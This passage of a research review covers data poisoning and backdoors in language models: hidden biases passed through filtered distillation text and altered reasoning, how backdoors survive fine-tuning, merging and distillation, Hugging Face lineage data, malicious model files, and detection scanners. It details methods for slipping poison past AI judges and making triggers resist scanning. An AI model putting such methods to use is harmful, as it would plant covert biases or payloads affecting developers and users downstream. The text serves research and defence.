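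In one test, altered reasoning for chemistry problems drew analogies to online privacy and mentioned a particular VPN company. The trained model then recommended that company in 69% of its answers about privacy, although the training data contained no questions on the subject. Teaching the model a false claim was harder, and it overstated how anonymous a VPN makes its users in 22% of answers. In a separate test with 200 poisoned examples among 20,000, the model imported an unverified software library in 98% of its web-scraping programs.

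The poisoned collection also improved the model's mathematics and science scores by 10 to 15 percentage points in most tests, because nearly all of the reasoning was good. A developer who judged the data by its effect on benchmarks would want to keep it.

Later training had little effect on the bias. A model that recommended a fictional textbook in 81% of relevant answers still did so in 80% after further fine-tuning on clean reasoning. In a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 60% to 51% after two rounds of preference training on mathematics, but with 100 test questions, a drop of that size could be due to chance.

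Neither test was severe, because the clean fine-tuning set was only as large as the poisoned one and little in either clean dataset would change how the model recommends products. By the gradient argument, training on answers to similar questions without the recommendation should weaken the bias faster. The preference training also cut the smaller model's score on a mathematics benchmark from 63.8% to 51.2%, so general damage to the model may explain part of the fall in bias.

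### Faint biases that cross model families

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tried to combine the secrecy of the number experiments with the reach of biased text. They told a Gemma teacher to favour a country, religion or politician while giving short answers to ordinary instructions. They then removed every answer that matched one of about 100 word patterns for the target or that an AI judge rated as even slightly favourable to it. The remaining answers looked like plain, concise replies.

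Students from several families still acquired the preference. The table shows how often three of them named the target when asked for a favourite. Students trained on clean data never named it.

| Student | Ronald Reagan | Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 6% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3 14B | 96% | 12% |

Unlike the number sequences, these answers probably still contained traces of meaning. One answer in the data favouring the United Kingdom listed "bin liners" among the things people forget to buy for a party, where an American would write "trash bags". Feng and colleagues report that later investigators attributed the transfer between model families to such traces, which people and AI judges could often identify by reading the data. Models from different families learn many of the same associations between wording and subject from human text, so the same trace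 can affect all of them. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) found that prejudice similarly passed to a Llama student through creative writing with no explicit words for the groups concerned.

The attack's success depended on the share of poisoned answers. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean answers worked about as well as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. The success of Souly and colleagues' backdoors depended instead on the number of poisoned examples. The poison in this attack had no trigger, so clean answers to similar prompts could counteract it.

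### Why a general trait passes more easily than a trigger

An invented example shows how quickly a faint bias can add up. Suppose each answer from a biased teacher is typically 1.01 times as likely to come from that teacher as from an unbiased one. One answer is too little to identify the teacher, but after 1,000 answers the combined factor is 1.01^1000, or about 21,000. Now suppose the factor is only 1.0001 when a backdoored teacher answers trigger-free prompts and is compared with a clean one. After 1,000 answers the combined factor is about 1.1, which is almost no evidence of which teacher wrote them.

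The backdoor is also harder to learn because the student must learn both the behaviour and the condition that triggers it. Feng and colleagues transferred a preference for cats to a student with 10,000 number sequences, while Dubiński and colleagues' French backdoor took millions when they used text alone. The models and training methods differed, so the comparison is rough.

Transfer depends most on whether the distillation prompts bring out the behaviour. The advertisements that appeared only in review summaries were in effect a backdoor with a topic as its trigger, and they passed to students almost completely because the distillation data included reviews. Draganov and colleagues also used their filtered text to give a student a backdoor that made it favour Catholicism when Reagan was mentioned. They had a model that favoured Reagan rewrite the prompts, so the data contained faint traces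 of both the trigger and the payload.

### Filtering the teacher's text

If a bias is spread thinly over a whole dataset, removing the most suspicious examples leaves most of the bias in place. Draganov and colleagues gave an AI judge a full description of their attack, including the target, and it flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned answers. The same kind of judge caught every poisoned example in several older attacks. But the test somewhat understates the judge's ability, because the attackers had already removed the answers that a similar judge flagged.

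The table shows how often a GPT-4.1 mini student named the target after each defence. Randomly removing a tenth of the data serves as the comparison.

| Target | Random removal | Judge that knew the target | Every answer paraphrased | Classifier trained on the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% | 34% |
| Ronald Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% | 56% |
| Joseph Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% | 0% |
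| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% | 36% |

Paraphrasing cut this student's rate by more than half for three of the four targets, a larger effect than Draganov and colleagues suggest when they call it marginal. It was less effective for the larger GPT-4.1. No defence worked for every target, and the classifier had trained on examples of the attack, which real defenders lack.

Openly biased text is easier to filter if the defender knows what to look for. Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues showed that their poisoned examples passed checks for toxicity, odd phrasing and general bias, but acknowledge that someone who knew the bias could find the examples by reading them. They ran these checks on the teacher's training data, where the advertisements were rare. In the student's data, the company appeared in thousands of answers, so counting unusual names would probably have revealed it.

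Altered reasoning is harder to find because it is long and mostly sound. *Thought-Transfer* tested an AI judge that looked for inconsistent reasoning. At a threshold that discarded 14% of clean examples, the judge removed 41% of the poisoned examples in which the new text was appended to the old, but only 18% of those in which another model had blended the two.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, examine the dataset as a whole instead. If a teacher wrote the data under an instruction s*, the average loss of the same model under any other instruction s is

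loss(s) = H + D(s*, s),

where H is the unavoidable uncertainty in the teacher's answers and D measures how differently the model answers under the two instructions. D is zero for the teacher's own instruction and positive for others, so the instruction that best predicts the data should reveal the hidden trait.

The researchers' method first learns a set of numbers that works like an instruction, because there are too many possible instructions to try them all. It then has the model put those numbers into words, and keeps the wordings that predict the data best. In 18 of 20 runs on number sequences, the resulting text named the teacher's favourite animal. The method also worked when the researchers mixed in unrelated data, as long as the mixture still changed the student's behaviour. It was less reliable when the teacher's preference came from a steering vector instead of an instruction.

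Developers can also question the finished student. Draganov and colleagues asked students directly about their preferences, and an AI judge flagged a problem in every test of the students with a general bias towards Reagan. However, it also flagged one in 30% of tests on a clean model, and it did much worse on the students with a backdoor. Questioning the student matters more when there is no teacher text to inspect. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, students learned only from their own answers and still picked up traits from the model that scored them.

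## Deployed model families: how far one compromised source could spread

How far a backdoor spreads depends on how well it survives and how many people build on the compromised model. Most evidence about which models people build on comes from Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models, where publishers can name the model they started from.

### How many descendants a popular model has

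In *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) used the site's records of 2,556,240 models, collected on 3 February 2026, to work out which models were built from which others. Their network links 685,139 models.

| Kind of model | Number | What happens to the parent's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 61,386 | No recorded parent |
| Fine-tune | 243,502 | Further training changes them |
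| Adapter | 270,177 | They stay fixed, and a small set of trained weights is added |
| Quantised copy | 124,908 | They are rounded to take up less memory |
| Merge | 14,455 | They are combined with other models' weights |

The categories overlap, since the counts add up to more than the total. Adapters and quantised copies are very common, and both keep the parent's weights largely intact. An adapter can still stop a payload from appearing, as LoRA training did in some of the Llama experiments. A quantised copy gets no further training, so a strong backdoor would probably survive in it.

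Qwen, Alibaba's model family, has the most descendants. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face report from August 2026 that counted 151,448 models built on Qwen and 82,506 built on Google's models. The Qwen total was 4.7 times that of Meta's Llama and was growing by roughly 180 to 210 models a day. Fortune (2026) reports Alibaba's own figure as more than 300,000. The two Qwen figures may differ because of how models were counted. For mid-2025, Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* reports over 113,000 models that used Qwen as a base, but over 200,000 that carried a Qwen tag.

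A backdoor in one Qwen model would reach only some of these descendants, because Alibaba has released more than 460 models and a derivative inherits weights only from those it was made from. Poisoned pretraining data could reach more of the family if Alibaba trained many models on it, but the backdoor would have to form separately in each one.

The largest connected group in Wei and colleagues' network contains 299,490 models (43.7% of the total), many more than any one backdoor could reach. The group includes BERT, GPT-2 and Qwen models, which are connected only because some later models list parents from more than one family. Backdoors in weights pass from parent to child, so a compromised Qwen model could not affect BERT.

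### Most derivatives have no descendants

Only 29,286 models in the network, about 4%, have both a parent and a child. For each of these, Wei and colleagues looked at the models that other people released in the next 90 days. They counted how many built on the model but not its parent (X), on the parent but not the model (Z), or on both (Y), and calculated

(X − Z) / (X + Y + Z).

The score is 1 if everyone switches to the new model and −1 if everyone keeps using its parent. The average was −0.53, and the most common score was close to −1. Positive scores were common only among models with about 149 or more direct descendants. An attacker who publishes a backdoored fine-tune therefore can't expect many people to build on it, unlike one who compromises a popular base model.

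Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models and found lineages nearly 40 generations long, though most are much shorter. One family starts from IBM's Granite 3.1 and has 146 descendants over five generations. Five of the base model's 18 children are fine-tunes and the rest are quantised copies. Only two of the fine-tunes have children of their own.

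Their data contained 191,072 links from a model to its fine-tune, 40,922 chains of two such links and 10,965 chains of three. They excluded merges from this count, so each model has only one parent. About 21% of the fine-tunes therefore started from another fine-tune, and about 6% from a fine-tune of a fine-tune.

Most fine-tunes are thus one recorded step from their base model, so experiments on a single round of fine-tuning are relevant to most of them. But the recorded steps can be misleading. For example, Alibaba's chat version of Qwen2.5-7B counts as a fine-tune of the base model, so any fine-tune of the chat version is already two steps from the base.

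### What the family trees leave out

About 29% of the 2.56 million models in Wei and colleagues' data have a usable parent listed. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports fewer than 30%. The rest include models that have no parent, so the share with an undeclared parent is unknown. According to *modelDNA* (2026), the field for naming a parent is optional, and Hugging Face does not check what publishers enter. If researchers found a backdoor in a popular model, they could warn the publishers of its declared descendants but would miss an unknown number of undeclared ones.

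Written descriptions fill only some of the gaps. Laufer and colleagues found that 67% of models had a description page, while Horwitz and colleagues say that more than half had none, perhaps because the two teams counted differently. Laufer and colleagues also found that a child model's description is, on average, about half as long as its parent's.

These family trees track weights, so they don't show which models learned from another model's text. A student distilled from a backdoored teacher would normally appear under the model whose weights it started from. The trees also leave out most of the datasets and other models that developers use to build a model.

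Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Model Maps*, traced these wider connections by hand for 15 model families. They recorded 1,161 datasets, models, websites and other sources, and 2,778 connections between them. Some sources were nine steps away from the finished model. The map of Olmo 3 alone has 681 sources and 1,357 connections.

Many of these connections could not carry a backdoor. For example, a benchmark used only to test a model does not change its weights. The most direct routes are training data, text written by other models, and inherited weights. A model that filters or scores training data could also contribute by letting poisoned text through or rewarding the payload. Still, the map shows that even a developer who trains a model from scratch depends on the work of many others.

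### Attacks on Hugging Face users

Recent attacks on Hugging Face users have relied on malicious code in the files distributed with a model. In May 2026, someone published a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. It had over 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The download included a script that installed information-stealing software on Windows computers. This is ordinary malware, and a model fine-tuned from the weights would not inherit it.

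In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. In the main campaign, the attacker hid a program for controlling Windows computers inside the model files. The attacker later changed the chat template, the text that the software adds around each user message, so that the model would print a command to unpack the program.

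The instruction to produce the dangerous command comes from the template, so the same weights would behave normally with a clean template. This could still look like a backdoor to a user, because the model produces the command. A fine-tuned model would inherit the problem only if its developer also copied the template.

Models with harmful behaviour in their weights have also appeared on public sites, but the known examples come from researchers. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes PoisonGPT, a demonstration model that was altered to give false answers but looked just like the real one. Microsoft's researchers downloaded two existing backdoored models from Hugging Face to test a detector, and the Gaperon developers released models with harmless triggers for others to study.

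None of these cases shows a malicious backdoor spreading from a model's weights to its descendants, and no such case seems to be publicly known. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened. A scan for malicious files cannot detect trained behaviour, and users who don't know the trigger may never set it off. If they did, they might take the harmful answer for an ordinary mistake.

### Flaws inherited by accident

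Models can also pass on unwanted behaviour without an attacker. Hong and colleagues point to an example in Anthropic's technical report on Claude 4. Anthropic had accidentally trained an early version of the model on false statements generated by Claude 3, and the model then repeated them.

This shows that a flaw can pass from one generation of a commercial model to the next through text. It is only an analogy for backdoors, however. The false statements were in the new model's training data, so it could learn them directly. There was no trigger, nobody had tried to hide the behaviour, and Anthropic noticed it. A backdoor passes through text much less easily when neither the trigger nor the payload appears there.

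Laufer and colleagues report that related models resemble each other in the labels and descriptions that publishers attached to them. They did not test how the models behaved, so the resemblance does not show that behaviour is inherited.

### One backdoor through several steps

Some of the earlier experiments tested whether a backdoor survived more than one step. Hu and colleagues put a backdoored model through three stages of post-training. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a model after merging it, and Arora and colleagues merged a model that had been fine-tuned from a compromised version of BERT. None of them then distilled the resulting model.

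Suppose an attacker poisons a base model. One developer fine-tunes it, another merges the fine-tune with other models, and a third uses the merged model to teach a student. A simple way to estimate the student's attack success rate would be to multiply the survival rates from separate experiments. Zhan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter agent kept 20% of its backdoor's success rate after clean fine-tuning. One of Arora and colleagues' instruction-following models kept about 2% after a merge. De Muri and colleagues' French backdoor reached 62.8% in a student. The product is

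0.20 × 0.02 × 0.628 ≈ 0.25%.

This makes the chain look almost harmless, but the calculation is wrong for several reasons.

First, a success rate is a poor measure of a backdoor's strength. As in the earlier merging example, let m be the payload's score minus the normal answer's score on a triggered prompt. Suppose m starts at 7 and each of three fine-tunes lowers it by 3.

| Stage | m | Attack success rate | Share of the previous rate |
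|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | 7 | 99.9% | – |
| After one fine-tune | 4 | 98% | 98% |
| After two | 1 | 73% | 74% |
| After three | −2 | 12% | 16% |

Each fine-tune does the same damage to the backdoor, but the success rate hardly changes at first and then collapses. Someone who measured only the first fine-tune and assumed the next two would have the same effect on the success rate would predict a final rate of about 95%.

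Fine-tuning can also make a backdoor more visible. In Hu and colleagues' largest model, the file-path backdoor's single-attempt rate rose from 3.8% to 48.7% during supervised fine-tuning, which taught the model the chat format. Dividing the second rate by the first gives a "survival rate" of more than 1,000%, which shows that the two measurements are not comparable.

The merging figure comes from the wrong situation, because it measures how much a clean partner dilutes a backdoor. In this chain, the merged models would normally all share the poisoned base. Suppose the three fine-tunes in the table had instead come from three separate developers who started from the same poisoned base. If m changes in proportion to the weights, averaging the models also averages m:

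(4 + 1 − 2) / 3 = 1,

which gives a success rate of 73%. If only the first model had a backdoor and m was −5 in the other two, the average would be −2 and the rate 12%. The same merging method can therefore give very different results depending on where the attacker planted the backdoor.

During distillation, the choice of prompts can matter more than the attack's success rate in the teacher. In De Muri and colleagues' study, the strongest of six ordinary backdoors barely passed to the student model, but in Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues' study, student models advertised on new tasks far more often than their teachers did.

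Multiplication also assumes that a backdoor with a success rate of zero is gone for good. A backdoor that is only suppressed, as in the pirate-trained Llama models, could reappear later in the chain.

Finally, average survival rates don't show the differences between backdoors, so multiplying them across steps can underestimate how many backdoors remain. Suppose half of all backdoors survive every step and the other half disappear at the first. After three steps, 50% remain, because every backdoor that survives the first step also survives the other two. Applying the first step's 50% survival rate to all three steps would give only 12.5%.

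The earlier results give a range for each step but not for the whole chain.

| Step | Conditions that weaken the backdoor | Conditions that preserve it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 7–20%, with clean data from the same task | Near 100% in some Llama models, with ordinary answers |
| Merging | 0%, with one backdoored model in three | Little dilution expected if all the models share the poisoned base |
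| Distillation | 0–3%, from text with no trigger in the prompts | 62% from text and 95–97% from probabilities, with the trigger at the end of some prompts |

Results from one model may not apply to another either. Li and colleagues tested several published attacks under the same conditions and found that success depended heavily on the model. Some attacks that edit weights directly had worked on older models but were less effective on newer ones. A backdoor that reportedly transferred between languages almost perfectly in larger models did not transfer at all in models with 1 to 4 billion parameters.

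The lineage figures can therefore show roughly how many models a compromised source would expose, but they are not a reliable guide to how many would misbehave.

### Tracing a compromised model's descendants

Better records would help people respond once someone finds a backdoor. Hong and colleagues argue that developers should disclose the datasets and models they used directly, as well as the ones those were built from. A developer could then trace a model back several steps to check for a compromised dataset.

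If a publisher leaves a parent out of its voluntary records or names the wrong one, researchers can often still identify the real parent from the weights. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a model still resembles its parent. *modelDNA* cites at least ten papers that found signs of lineage after fine-tuning, merging or other changes. Its own method reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 7-billion-parameter model, about 1% to 2% of the file at the usual precision.

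The same approach can work on merges. If a model is a weighted average of possible parents,

θ_merged = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + w₃θ₃,

then a sample of its weights is enough to estimate how much each parent contributed. *modelDNA* checks its estimates against merges whose recipes are public. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) addresses longer chains. In one kind of test, the method has to pick out a model's parent and grandparent from ten candidates.

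These methods rely on inherited weights, so they are unlikely to identify the teacher of a distilled student that started from a different model. They can identify models that may be affected, but determining which ones still have the backdoor requires testing each descendant with the trigger, if it is known.

### Scanning models for unknown triggers

IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, spent several years trying to find backdoors when the trigger is unknown. Its TrojAI programme began work in 2020 and focused on checking finished models, because organisations often use models whose training data they can't inspect.

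*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, compares two main approaches to detecting backdoors. One looks for statistical oddities in the weights. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has similar models for comparison, but is much less effective on large ones. The other, trigger inversion, searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. It takes more computation but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions.

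Searching for a trigger is particularly hard in language models because there are so many possible inputs. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token triggers. Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved "security crisis" and consider traditional detection methods computationally infeasible for them.

They also found that models can develop "natural" trojans without an attacker. For example, a model might learn to recognise cows by the grass around them, and someone could exploit that mistake as they would a planted trigger. Such a weakness is a real problem, but finding one isn't evidence of tampering. Even when a scanner finds a planted backdoor, Reese and colleagues say that nobody can yet be certain of removing it completely.

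Microsoft researchers have developed a way to avoid searching every possible input. Microsoft (2026) presents the work as a basis for scanning open models at scale. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe how the scanner uses the model's own memory of its poisoned training data. It works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and collects 510 outputs. Backdoored models often respond with examples from their poisoned training data.
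2. It looks for pieces of text that keep recurring in the outputs.
3. It adds each piece to ordinary prompts and measures its effect on the model, then keeps the ten most suspicious candidates.
4. It tests whether any of the ten causes a large change in the model's answers.

The third step gives each candidate x a score,

L(x) = average over prompts of (γL_attention + δL_entropy + ζL_divergence),

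where γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each part. The attention term is low when the model pays little attention to the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. The entropy term is low when the model becomes unusually certain of its next words, and the divergence term is low when its normal answer becomes unlikely. A real trigger often has all three effects, so the scanner keeps the candidates with the lowest scores.

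Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

| Models tested | Number flagged |
|---|---|
| Backdoor that produces a fixed output | 36 of 41 |
| Backdoor that inserts security flaws in code | 5 of 6 |
| No backdoor | 0 of 13 |

These results are good but cover a narrow range of attacks. The researchers made 39 of the 41 fixed-output models themselves, using the same trigger and payload. The models differed in base model, fine-tuning method and random seed. The 88% detection rate therefore mostly shows that the scanner can find one backdoor in many models, and the rate may be lower for other backdoors.

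The scanner also did somewhat better than BAIT, an existing method that works only on fixed outputs. For example, it found the backdoor in 83% of the Llama models, while BAIT found it in 77%.

The scanner raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21% at 95% confidence. Even a low rate would matter on a site as large as Hugging Face. Suppose 10 of 100,000 models have a backdoor, and the scanner catches nine of them but wrongly flags 1% of clean models. It would then flag about 1,000 clean models along with the nine backdoored ones. However, the scanner provides a suspected trigger for each flagged model, so a person could check the results more easily than with a simple warning.

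The scanner doesn't require the trigger in advance, but its last step tests for particular payloads, such as answers that become nearly identical or security flaws in code. A backdoor that slightly biased the model's advice would need a different test. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly tested fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger. That would make scanning harder, because part of a trigger is often enough to set off an ordinary backdoor.

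### Why scanning the source may not be enough

Scanning a popular base model before anyone builds on it could protect many descendants at once. It may also be easier than scanning the descendants, because later training could make a model less likely to repeat its poisoned data while leaving the backdoor in place. The main experiments did not test this, because they used models backdoored through supervised fine-tuning and not trained further.

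The scanner may find little trace of other backdoors. When prompted with chat formatting, a model might not reproduce text from its pretraining, especially if the poison was ordinary prose like Hu and colleagues' stated rules. A distilled student may never have been trained on a poisoned example, as with some of De Muri and colleagues' triggers made of common words.

A scan of the source could also miss behaviour that only later fine-tuning activates, as in Gloaguen and colleagues' models. Li and colleagues found that defences designed for one phase of fine-tuning rarely work against attacks from another phase. Developers who build on a scanned model, or on one derived from it, therefore still need to test the result after each major change.
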